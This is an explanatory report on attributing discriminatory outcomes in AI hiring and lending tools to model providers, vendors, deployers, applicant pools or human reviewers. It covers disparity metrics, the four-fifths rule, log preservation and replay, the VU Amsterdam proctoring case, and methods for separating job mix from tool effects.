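# Tracing Discriminatory Outcomes to a General Model's Provider or to Its Deployer

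## Who controls what in a system built on a general model

Many employers and lenders now make decisions about people using software built on a general AI model. A general model is a large model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that one company trains and many others adapt to their own purposes. Sometimes such a system rejects one group of people more often than another. Attribution means tracing that difference to its source, which may be the general model, further training or instructions that another company added, documents the system looks up, the mix of people who applied, or what staff do with the output.

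Up to three kinds of organisation are involved in a single decision. The provider trains the general model and supplies it to others. A vendor builds a finished tool on that model, such as a résumé screener, and sells it. The deployer is the employer, lender or other body that uses the tool on real people. Some deployers build their own tools on the provider's model, and some vendors buy parts from other vendors. A component is any part of the system that someone can change separately, from the model down to the passing score.

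### One application, step by step

For example, an employer might screen applicants with a vendor's tool. Someone applies for a payroll job and uploads a résumé as a PDF. A parser, which the vendor wrote or licensed, converts the file to plain text and extracts fields such as job titles and dates. The employer has the original file but may never see the extracted version, so if the parser drops a line, a two-year job can look like a two-year gap without anyone at the employer noticing.

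The text then goes to the base model, the general model as the provider supplies it. The provider chose the training data and holds the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most vendors send text to the model over the internet and get text back, without seeing the weights or the training data. If the provider publishes the weights, the vendor can download and inspect them, but the training data often stays private. The provider also decides when to update or retire a hosted version.

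Most vendors of specialised tools modify the base model, often by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case old résumés paired with recruiters' decisions. The vendor chooses the examples, but if the model is closed, the training runs on the provider's machines and the vendor never holds the resulting weights. The employer may have supplied some of the old decisions, in which case the examples partly reflect its own past hiring habits. It can examine the records it supplied, but it can't see what the model learned from them.

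The system sends the model each résumé with a prompt, the written instructions for the task, such as rating the applicant's fit for the job out of 100. The vendor writes the fixed part of the prompt and usually keeps it secret, the employer adds a job description and some preferences through a settings page, and the provider may place its own rules above both. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses this layering as an example of a step where it is hard to tell whose change led to the final behaviour.

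The tool may also use retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in a document library and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The library might hold the employer's competency guide or profiles of its successful staff. The employer fills the library and can read all of it, but the vendor's search program picks the passages for each résumé. Unless someone logs those passages, nobody can tell afterwards which ones the model received.

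The system gives each applicant a score on a scale the vendor designed. The employer sets the cutoff, often by keeping the vendor's default. Applicants below the cutoff go no further. A recruiter reads the remaining applications with their scores visible and decides whom to call. Only the employer controls and observes this last step, and the vendor may never learn who got the job. A rejected applicant sees only the job advert and the rejection email.

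*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026), a review of research and of three laws on hiring software, describes this uneven split of control and visibility as common in hiring. Employers choose the vendor and the settings but cannot inspect the algorithms, and they often get a high-level summary instead of documentation. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of the contexts in which customers use them. Outside auditors have limited access to both, and job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed have no duty to share applicant data that an audit may need. The review does not count how many employers are in this position.

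### Measuring the difference

The running example from here on is a hypothetical screener with invented numbers. Applicants pass if they score at or above the cutoff. In Group A, 1,800 of 6,000 applicants pass (30%). In Group B, 840 of 4,000 pass (21%).

The outcome gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of a favourable outcome, in percentage points, which here is 30 − 21 = 9 points. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, which here is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. The same gap can correspond to different ratios. If the screener passed 90% of group A and 81% of group B, the gap would still be 9 points, but the ratio would be 0.90.

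Neither number is enough to establish that anyone broke the law. US employment law recognises two main forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, for instance by instructing a screener to mark down women. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A rule against career breaks might qualify if it screens out more women and the employer can't show that the job requires it. Disparate impact needs no proof of intent, according to a 2026 explainer in the National Law Review. Statistics can also support a claim of disparate treatment, according to the same article, because a large gap that an employer can't explain can be circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination.

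US agencies have long used a rule of thumb for disparate impact. Under the federal guidelines on employee selection in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The invented screener's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. To reach 0.80, Group B would need a pass rate of 24%, which means 960 people passing instead of 840. For its pass rate to equal the highest group's, 1,200 would have to pass.

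The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

The four-fifths rule is very unreliable when there are few applicants. The statistical study *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculated the rule's error rates for a range of true pass rates and concluded that it misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags fair procedures. Both errors appear in a simple calculation with two groups of 50 applicants. If every applicant has a 30% chance of passing, luck alone will push the ratio of the groups' pass rates below four-fifths in roughly 45%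 of hiring rounds. If the true chances are instead those of the invented screener, 30% for group A and 21% for group B, group B's observed rate will still reach four-fifths of group A's more than a third of the time, and the rule will miss a real difference.

With 10,000 applicants, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap between the two groups. The overall pass rate is 2,640 in 10,000, or 26.4%. If both groups had that underlying rate, the gap would have a standard error of √(0.264 × 0.736 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)), or about 0.9 percentage points. The observed gap is ten times as large. This doesn't establish the cause, since the two groups might, for example, have applied for different jobs.

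The result also depends on where in the hiring process one measures. Sharma and Molamohammadi find the rules unclear on whether the four-fifths test applies at screening, at interview or at the final offer. If an employer's screener has a ratio of 0.70 but recruiters later favour group B, the ratio among hires could exceed 0.80. A parallel federal regulation, in the copy that Chan Robles hosts, lists when agencies may examine the individual components of a selection process. These components are things like a height requirement or a ban on arrest records, and the text gives no guidance on whether a prompt or a retrieval library would count.

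The rule's future is in doubt. *Title VII and AI* (2023), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, discussed how existing law might apply to AI selection tools. The agency has since changed course. Its regulatory agenda, as summarised by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, projected a final repeal of the selection guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) recounts that the Justice Department went further in June 2026, challenging the constitutionality of the EEOC's reading of the disparate-impact provisions. Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, and repealing the guidelines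 would not change that.

### Three questions inside "attribution"

An investigator who reports that the nine-point gap is "down to the model" could mean any of three things: that the base model produced the gap, so a different model would shrink it; that the provider could have foreseen and prevented the problem; or that the provider is legally answerable to the people the screener rejected. The first claim needs tests on the system, the second needs records of what each company knew and could do, and the third needs statutes and contracts.

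The answers can point to three different companies. Imagine another screener, also invented, whose provider replaces its model with a newer version. The new version marks down résumés with career breaks, which more women than men have, so women's pass rate drops. Nothing else in the system has changed, so the provider's base model produced the new gap. But the provider sells the same model for coding, translation and customer service, and has never seen this screener's prompt or cutoff. The vendor knew the date of the switch, kept a file of test résumés and could have stayed on the old version while it compared the two versions' scores, but it made no comparison. The employer heard nothing about the switch, but it rejected the applicants and is liable under Title VII for discriminatory screening.

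The middle answer is debatable. A provider that advertises its model for recruitment has more reason to test it on résumés than one that doesn't, and an employer that tracked its monthly pass rates would have seen the drop. The legal answer also varies, because statutes divide the duties between the parties in different ways and a vendor may in some circumstances be liable as the employer's agent. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that the company legally required to correct a problem may not be the one technically able to do so, with no obligation to coordinate. In the example, the employer must stop the harm but cannot change the model. It can lower the cutoff, stop using the tool or complain to the vendor.

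### Whether the components come apart

The career-break example was easy because only one thing changed. In most investigations, several components have been in place together from the start, and some researchers doubt that their contributions can be separated. Neumann and Singh describe such systems as cascades, in which each component's output alters the next one's input, so effects can grow, shrink or cancel. Their example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the combined text a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The passing complaint ends up on file as a formal report. Each component may have done roughly what its maker intended, and testing any one alone could easily have missed the problem.

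On this account, three properties make cascades hard to separate into their parts. The first is non-modularity, meaning that components blend, so it isn't clear from the finished system what each contributed. The second is opacity, since each company generally sees only the part it manages. Publishing a model's weights only partly helps, because the software around the model can stay hidden. The third is dynamism, meaning that some components may run only under certain conditions, so the same tool can process two applications differently. If a screener sent résumés in other languages through a translation service first, an audit that used only English résumés would never test that service.

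Even the list of components depends on who draws it up. Neumann and Singh describe a content-moderation service that looks like a single component from outside but contains a model, several filters and a review queue. The employer in the résumé example might likewise see one component, "the score", where the vendor sees a parser, a fine-tuned model, a prompt and a search program. An employer's finding that "the score" produced the gap may be correct but of little use to the vendor.

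*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the blended components to a soup and also defines non-modularity more exactly. It treats each component as the product of some operation on the components upstream of it. A chain is non-modular when two different sets of operations would yield a final component with the same behaviour. For example, if a fine-tuned model scores career breaks harshly, someone who has only the finished model can't tell whether it came from a harsh base model and neutral examples or from a neutral base model and harsh examples.

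Asking each company to explain its own part may not solve this. Hopkins and colleagues study a hiring tool whose output is y = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)), where x is the applicant's information, each f is an upstream service and h is the last company's own model. Each company fits a linear approximation of how its part behaves near a given applicant and passes it down the chain, and the last company combines the approximations into one explanation. Each approximation contains some error. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include independent errors at each link, the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, combined explanations differed more from those computed with full access as chains grew longer and wider. They also tended to overstate how much an applicant would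 have to change to get a different result. The size of the effect in a commercial screener is unknown, but an employer that combines a vendor's explanation with a provider's should not expect the result to be as reliable as the separate explanations.

There is much less reason for pessimism when an investigator can change one part of the system and run it again. The soup definition concerns what one can infer from a finished component, and an investigator can learn far more from such a test. For example, they can change a cutoff or a prompt, or temporarily empty a retrieval library, while keeping everything else the same. Neumann and Singh concede that some mechanisms "can remain separable and individually auditable", depending on the components and on how closely one looks. Their conceptual article also relies on illustrations and a survey of existing audits, and doesn't measure a cascade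 in a working product.

Hopkins and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence that the base model's effect can be isolated. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, separately varying how strongly a fairness requirement constrained the base model and the fine-tuned model. They kept the base and fine-tuning data alike so that a change of data couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the base model. The choice of requirement for the base model mattered more than the choice for the fine-tuned model in determining the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the final model could reach. But the setting was favourable, because the models were small, the task was to tell land birds from water birds, fine-tuning changed only the last layer, and one research team controlled everything.

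Access is therefore a large part of the dispute, but not all of it, because two components can together produce an effect that neither has alone. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that auditors test components both in isolation and in combination. How much of this testing a party can do depends on its access to the system. In the invented screener, the employer can use its saved scores to calculate pass rates at a different cutoff, without running the model. It needs the vendor's help to rerun 10,000 résumés with a different prompt. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model is possible only if someone still has that version of the base model, and if the model is closed, that has to be the provider.

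## Collecting the records: logs, versions and who holds them

Changing one component and rerunning a system is informative only if someone can still run the original system. An investigation therefore starts by replaying logged inputs through the same version and settings. If a replay of the invented screener again passes roughly 1,800 of group A's 6,000 applicants and 840 of group B's 4,000, the investigator can change the prompt or the model and attribute any further difference to that change. If it doesn't, something has changed since the original decisions, and any tests will measure today's system instead of the one that rejected people.

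Investigators often struggle to get the records they need. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 US lawsuits, settlements and regulatory actions. They report that even when an agency can compel disclosure, companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they documented the system badly or are withholding something. Investigators may then have to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs, and no systematic method exists for doing this. The 15 cases are not exhaustive, since many state filings and agency records never reach a searchable database.

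### What a replay needs

For each résumé, the investigator needs the following records. Between them, the employer and the vendor usually hold these records, and the provider may briefly have a copy of its model's inputs and outputs.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What nobody can test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input: the uploaded file and the parsed text | Employer (file), vendor (parsed text) | Anything that requires a rerun, including whether the parser lost part of the résumé |
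| Full prompt, exactly as the model received it | Vendor; the employer has its own job description and settings | Whether the instructions lowered some scores |
| Retrieved passages and version of the search index | Vendor (passages, index), employer (original documents) | Whether the document library affected the score |
| Model identifier and date of the request | Vendor | Whether the gap opened when the model changed |
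| Sampling settings | Vendor | Whether a different score on a second run is due to chance |
| Output: the model's full reply and the final score | Vendor; the employer often has only the score | Whether a replay matches the original result |
| Cutoff, with the dates of any changes | Employer | Whether the score or a recruiter rejected someone |
| Human action: who did what, when, and whether they saw the score | Employer | How far recruiters followed the scores |
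| Group data | Employer, if anyone | Whether there is a gap at all |

A saved template is a poor substitute for the full prompt, because the vendor's software fills in the job description, résumé and retrieved passages each time. The search program finds those passages through an index, a processed copy of the library. The index changes whenever the employer adds or deletes a document, so a rerun in April may find different passages from the original run in March. If the vendor logged the March passages, the investigator can insert them into the prompt and skip the search.

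Group data is often missing. When the insurer Allstate settled a case over allegedly discriminatory premiums, it had no record of its policyholders' race and so could not identify the people to notify, as Chien and colleagues recount. Investigators sometimes estimate race from surnames and home addresses using census data, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, but errors in the estimates make the comparison between groups less accurate. If a method put a random 10% of each group in the invented screener into the other group, the people labelled A would have a pass rate of 1,704 in 5,800 (29.4%) and those labelled B a rate of 936 in 4,200 (22.3%). The measured gap would be about seven points instead of nine.

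### Preserving the system

The first step is to freeze the configuration, because a vendor can overwrite a prompt in seconds. The vendor saves dated copies of the parser, the fixed prompt, the search program and index, and the code that turns the model's reply into a score. The employer saves its job descriptions, settings and cutoff, and the history of changes to them. In the meantime, the employer can stop using the tool on applicants and keep a frozen copy for testing.

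Next, the vendor pins the model version. Providers often offer a hosted model under both a general name, which points to the current version, and dated names, which each point to a fixed version. A vendor that has been using the general name should switch to the dated one at once. It also has to work out which version scored which applicants from its request dates and the provider's release notes. For a fine-tuned model, the vendor needs the identifiers of both the tuned version and the base model.

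Then both companies export their logs, with timestamps and a common identifier that links each résumé to its prompt, output and eventual outcome. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets anyone confirm later that nobody has edited the export. The investigator runs the replay only after these steps, then compares its results with the original decisions.

### How close a replay should come

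A language model given the same input twice usually can't be expected to produce exactly the same output. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software around it normally picks at random among the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so identical inputs should produce identical outputs.

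The same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through an open-weight model at that setting and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in batches of varying size, which changed the order of some sums and therefore their rounding errors. When He rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were the same. This fix requires control of the server, which the user of a hosted model doesn't have.

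This randomness matters more when the investigator is studying a person than when they are studying a group. Suppose that 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B score so close to the invented screener's cutoff that each has an even chance of passing on any run, while everyone else always gets the same result. Two runs of the unchanged system would give different results for roughly 500 people, but the pass rates would barely change. The number passing would have a standard deviation of √(600 × 0.25), or about 12 people, in group A and √(400 × 0.25), or 10 people, in group B, which is 0.20 and 0.25 percentage points of the two groups. The difference between the gaps in two runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × √(0.20² + 0.25²), or about 0.46 points, so a replay should usually give a gap within about 0.9 points of the original nine. If it gave 7.5, the investigator should look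 for a component that had changed.

A single replay establishes almost nothing about a borderline applicant, and even 20 would estimate that person's chance of passing only to within about 22 percentage points either way.

The investigator also can't rely on the size of the gap alone, since a newer model might pass the same number of people from each group but choose different people. Running the replay twice is a useful check. If the two replays differ on 500 applicants but each differs from the original log on 1,500, chance doesn't explain the mismatch with the log.

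### Why old decisions are hard to reproduce

A provider's update to a model can change its results on identical inputs. In an early demonstration, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A tool that requested only "GPT-4" would have switched versions without its vendor changing anything. The test did not involve hiring, so it doesn't show how much an update would change a screener's outcome gap, but it shows why a log needs to record the exact version.

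Pinning only delays this problem, because providers eventually retire dated versions too, though they may keep the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A provider may therefore still be able to run a replay that a vendor can't, if it agrees to or a court orders it to.

The provider's logs are unlikely to fill gaps in the vendor's. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for companies building on its models allowed it to keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. A rejected applicant in the US generally has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge with the EEOC, so the provider may have deleted its logs before the applicant files.

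A court can order a provider to pause its deletion of logs. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have erased. The duty lasted until that September and did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements. An investigator who wants to use a provider's logs has to ask early, and should check the retention terms that applied on the date of the decision under investigation.

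### Outputs, logs and weights

An investigator who has only the invented screener's scores and decisions can calculate the outcome gap at any cutoff, if group data exists. If they can also submit new résumés, they can find out whether the whole system reacts to a name or a career break, but they still can't tell whether the reaction comes from the prompt, the fine-tuning or the base model.

An investigator with full logs can learn much more. The logs will show whether group B's pass rate dropped on the day the vendor changed its prompt, though an unusual batch of applicants that day could also explain a drop. They can also show whether the parser failed more often on one group's résumés, or whether the search program retrieved different passages for them. With the vendor's cooperation, the investigator can replay the same résumés with one component changed. Logs can't explain why the base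 model scored a given text as it did.

Access to the model's weights helps with that, and it lets the investigator keep a copy in case the model is retired. It also gives them the probabilities behind each answer, which some hosted services withhold. If the model gave a score of 69 a probability of 48% and a score of 70 a probability of 47%, the investigator can see that the applicant was almost equally likely to get either score, without running the file dozens of times. Someone with the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned version can compare the two directly.

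Even someone with the model's weights could not reproduce a single decision without the prompts and retrieved passages. Complete logs and a vendor willing to run tests are usually more useful than the weights alone for explaining a particular gap in outcomes. In a US lawsuit, the parties can seek such records through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence. A 2026 order in the case against the hiring-software company Workday dealt with discovery.

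### The exam software at VU Amsterdam

The outcome of one Dutch discrimination case depended heavily on login records. Robin Pocornie, a master's student at VU Amsterdam, took exams from home in 2020–21. The university used Proctorio, monitoring software that had to detect a student's face through the webcam before it released the questions. Pocornie, who is Black, received messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", had to log in again during an exam, and sat with a lamp shining in her face so the software would detect her. The software analysed faces instead of text, but VU was in much the same position as an employer that buys a screening tool, because it had login data but depended on the vendor for evidence about the algorithm.

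The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, issued an interim decision in December 2022. Its press release, *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), gives two grounds for presuming discrimination. Academic research had found that face detection generally works less well on darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had inconvenienced Pocornie several times. The university then had to prove that it had not discriminated.

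VU's evidence at that stage was weak. It cited an outside study commissioned by Proctorio, but the study was not public and the Institute could not examine it. The education minister had already told parliament that VU relied on this confidential study, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of written questions and answers, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022). VU also submitted login data, which the Institute found incomplete because it did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students. The data did not even include the other students' average login time, according to *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, published by the Utrecht University news site DUB. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to provide better evidence.

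With the additional evidence, the Institute reached the opposite conclusion in October 2023. It found that Pocornie had not experienced more problems than other students. It attributed a slow check and a restart to causes such as a poor internet connection or her glasses, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* reports that Pocornie entered each of 15 exams within a minute, except for one two-minute delay, when a support chat identified her glasses as the problem. The software opens such a chat automatically after a failed webcam test. Since no other exam had a chat transcript, Proctorio concludes that she never needed more than two attempts.

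These records are reasonable evidence that she lost little time getting into her exams, but much weaker evidence that the software worked equally well for her. A login time doesn't include what a student did beforehand, so if she had already switched on a lamp, the log would contain only a quick, successful check. Glasses also don't rule out skin colour as a cause, since a detector that performs worse on dark skin might also perform worse with glare. Someone could have tested this by changing the lighting or skin tone in the original webcam images and running them through the same version of the detector.

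The comparison with other students can show whether Pocornie had an unusual amount of trouble, but testing the software's effect on dark-skinned students in general would require group data. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, analysed a VU professor's statistical report for the university and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination. In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), it also objected that the Institute had considered her case in isolation. The Institute acknowledged that its non-binding decision covered only her case and that such software might discriminate in other situations, as NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reported.

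The broadcaster RTL Nieuws ran a database of face images through the detection software and found that it performed worst on Black faces. Proctorio replied that the test was unrealistic because none of the images came from a webcam, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL Nieuws*. This objection has some merit, since a detector may behave differently on webcam images, but it would be stronger if Proctorio had published a comparable test on images from real exams.

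### How long companies must keep logs

VU took seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint, a delay that the Institute held to be discriminatory, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). That is longer than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. The Act requires high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, to record events automatically. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control. The Act defines the provider of a high-risk system as the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. For a résumé screener, that is normally the vendor, not the company behind the base model.

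These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new date covers employment and access to essential services, including credit (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already on the market by then may get a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly. Companies that supply general models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025, but these concern documentation of the model, not logs of its use.

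Even when the rules apply, the logs they require may not be enough to replay a decision. The Act states what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in operation, but doesn't list the fields a résumé screener must record, so a vendor might comply without storing every full prompt or retrieved passage. The amendment may help more with group data, which EU privacy law often prevents companies from using. It extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

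California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, set a much longer period. Employers must keep applications, selection criteria and automated-decision data for four years. That data includes the system's inputs and outputs and anything used to customise the system for that employer. If a Californian employer used the invented screener, much of this would be on the vendor's servers. The employer would need a contract that lets it export the data or obliges the vendor to keep it for four years, even if the employer stops being a customer.

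## Separating the applicant pool and human choices from the system

Part of an outcome gap can come from differences in what groups apply for. If one group applies mostly for jobs with low pass rates, or for types of loan that a lender usually refuses, its overall success rate will be lower even if the system treats everyone alike. An investigator can measure this effect from the saved decisions, without rerunning the system, as long as the records show what each person applied for.

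### Splitting the gap by job

Applicants to the invented screener wanted one of two jobs:

| | Group A applicants | Group A passed | Group B applicants | Group B passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 3,000 | 1,200 (40%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) |
| Job Y | 3,000 | 600 (20%) | 3,000 | 480 (16%) |
| Both | 6,000 | 1,800 (30%) | 4,000 | 840 (21%) |

Group A's applicants split evenly between the jobs, but three-quarters of group B's applied for job Y, where fewer people pass. If group B had also split evenly, its pass rate would have been (0.5 × 36%) + (0.5 × 16%), or 26%. Statisticians call this calculation standardisation. Group B's actual rate is 21%, so the mix of jobs explains 5 points of the 9-point gap between the groups. The other 4 points are a gap between applicants for the same job.

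Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, which is about 2.2 standard errors in job X and 4 in job Y. The adverse impact ratio is 0.90 in job X and 0.80 in job Y, so neither job falls below the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the two jobs combined is 0.70.

When the gap differs between jobs, the split depends on which group's mix is applied to the other. Suppose group B's pass rates were 30% in job X and 18% in job Y, still 21% overall. Applying group A's mix to group B would raise group B's rate to 24%, so the mix would explain 3 points of the gap. Applying group B's mix to group A would lower group A's rate from 30% to 25%, so the mix would explain 5 points. Both calculations are legitimate, and the investigator should report the gap in each job as well.

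Regression adjustment extends this approach to many factors at once. It estimates how the chance of passing changes with each factor while the others stay the same. For the invented screener, it would give a pass rate of 40%, minus 20 points for applying to job Y and minus 4 points for belonging to group B. With experience, qualifications and location added, some combinations would contain very few people. Estimates for those combinations would depend on the assumption that the factors combine in a simple way, and can mislead if it is wrong. In the altered example, where the gap is 10 points in job X and 2 in job Y, a simple linear regression would give a single gap of about 4.7 points.

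Pooling results across jobs can also hide a gap between groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics researchers had earlier published similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found that 10.62% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below four-fifths for Black applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the true figures could differ.

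### When an adjustment hides discrimination

The five points that come from the mix of jobs may still reflect discrimination. Group B's applicants may have preferred job Y, but the advert for job X may rarely have reached them, or a recruiter may have steered them away from it. The four-point figure is better for judging the screener, which didn't determine which job anyone applied for, but it would be misleading as a measure of the employer's whole hiring process.

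In some systems, staff choose which jobs people are considered for. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search a vendor's platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. The agency matched women to vacancies with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. It shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men for full-time roles, while women did slightly better for part-time roles. The overall result still looked fair, because women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired.

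Adjusting for salary or contract type would remove part of the disparity the audit was meant to detect. Galdón-Clavell also argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the full-time gap, because staff made the matches. That claim is slightly too strong, since staff may have considered the hours candidates wanted, and the audit had no data on skills or experience.

Credit scores raise a similar problem. Chien and colleagues describe how redlining, the past practice of refusing loans to minority neighbourhoods, can lower people's credit scores today, and how insurers, landlords and employers then use those scores. A regression that controls for credit score compares people with equal scores, so it can't detect harm that operates through the score. An investigator should therefore report the gap between groups with and without each adjustment, and find out who or what determined each factor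 adjusted for. Adjusting for a licence that the job legally requires is much easier to defend than adjusting for previous salary.

### Why a tool can pass the vendor's tests and fail elsewhere

If the vendor of the invented screener had tested it on a pool in which both groups split evenly between the jobs, it would have found pass rates of 30% and 26%, a ratio of 0.87. The employer's ratio is 0.70 with the same scoring. Sharma and Molamohammadi mention the related problem that a system trained on one company's data can show bias when another company uses it on different applicants. For example, a tool that marks down career breaks would do little damage among recent graduates but much more at an employer that recruits parents returning to work.

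The ratio of the groups' pass rates also depends on the cutoff. Suppose that another tool's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 10 and averages of 60 in the first group and 57 in the second. At a cutoff of 50, 84% of the first group and 76% of the second pass, a ratio of 0.90. At a cutoff of 70, 16% and 10% pass, and the ratio falls to 0.61. A vendor that tested only the lower cutoff would not know how much lower the ratio would be for a more selective employer.

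Some tests don't measure selection. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a case study in which choosing a model for its equal performance across groups can still lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones. Legal audits can have the same weakness as vendors' tests. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its rules sometimes let an audit use data from other employers (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

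With the vendor's help, an investigator can separate the applicant pool from the model by keeping one of them fixed. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of past applicants on 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. They wanted to know whether every model would reject the same person, and found no such case. The same method would work for attribution, because if two employers' models produce different gaps on the same applicants at the same cutoff, the applicant pool can't be the reason. An investigator could also keep the model fixed, since 42 pymetrics models served more than one company. If two companies use the same model and cutoff, any difference between their gaps at that stage must come from their applicants.

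### Three comparisons that isolate the tool

The four-point gap that remains within jobs could still come from differences in qualifications. If the vendor won't rerun the system, an investigator can look for cases where the applicants are similar but the tool's influence varies.

One option is to compare deployers that have a feature switched on with deployers that have it off. Workday has also drawn on this contrast in its defence. If the average gap is 9 points with the feature on and 6 with it off, the feature appears to add 3 points. This assumes the two groups of employers would otherwise have had the same gap, which is doubtful if, for example, employers with huge numbers of applicants are more likely to switch scoring on. It is probably wrong if applicants' qualifications differ between the groups, or if the gaps already differed before the feature existed. A much stronger comparison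 is for one employer to switch the feature off for a randomly chosen half of its applicants.

An evaluator can also compare the same deployer before and after it adopted the tool, assuming that nothing else affecting the gap changed at the same time. In Barcelona, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or any deliberate intervention. If the agency had installed a bias-reduction tool in 2019, an evaluator making this comparison might have credited the tool with much of the decline. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%. If the ratio between men's and women's rates had stayed the same, this would have left a gap of about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed.

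Signs that something other than the tool may have changed the gap include a gap that was already changing before adoption, a shift in the mix of applicants, and a similar change in jobs where the employer didn't use the tool. An investigator can partly correct for these other influences by subtracting the change at a similar employer that never adopted the tool. If the adopter's gap rose from 6 points to 9 while the other employer's rose from 5 to 7, the estimated effect is 1 point instead of 3. This method assumes that the two gaps would have moved in parallel without the tool, which the investigator can check against data from earlier years.

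The last option is to compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff. People who score 69 and 71 are usually very similar, so if recruiters call 10% of those just below a cutoff of 70 and 30% of those just above, the recommendation probably accounts for the 20-point jump. The jump helps measure the tool's decisional weight, meaning how far its output determines the decision in practice. If the jump is 20 points for group A but only 10 for group B, a recommendation helps group B's applicants less.

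This comparison assumes that nobody can manipulate scores to pass the cutoff and that nothing else changes there. An unusual cluster of applicants just above the cutoff, or a sudden change in their experience or qualifications, suggests that an assumption is wrong. An investigator who doesn't know what staff saw might also look for the jump in the wrong place. pymetrics advised a cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some employers received three colours or five tiers instead. Even a perfect comparison at the cutoff can't show whether the scores are biased, because it only compares people with nearly equal scores. If the tool deducted 15 points for every career break, applicants on either side of the cutoff, at 69 and 71, could both have lost those points.

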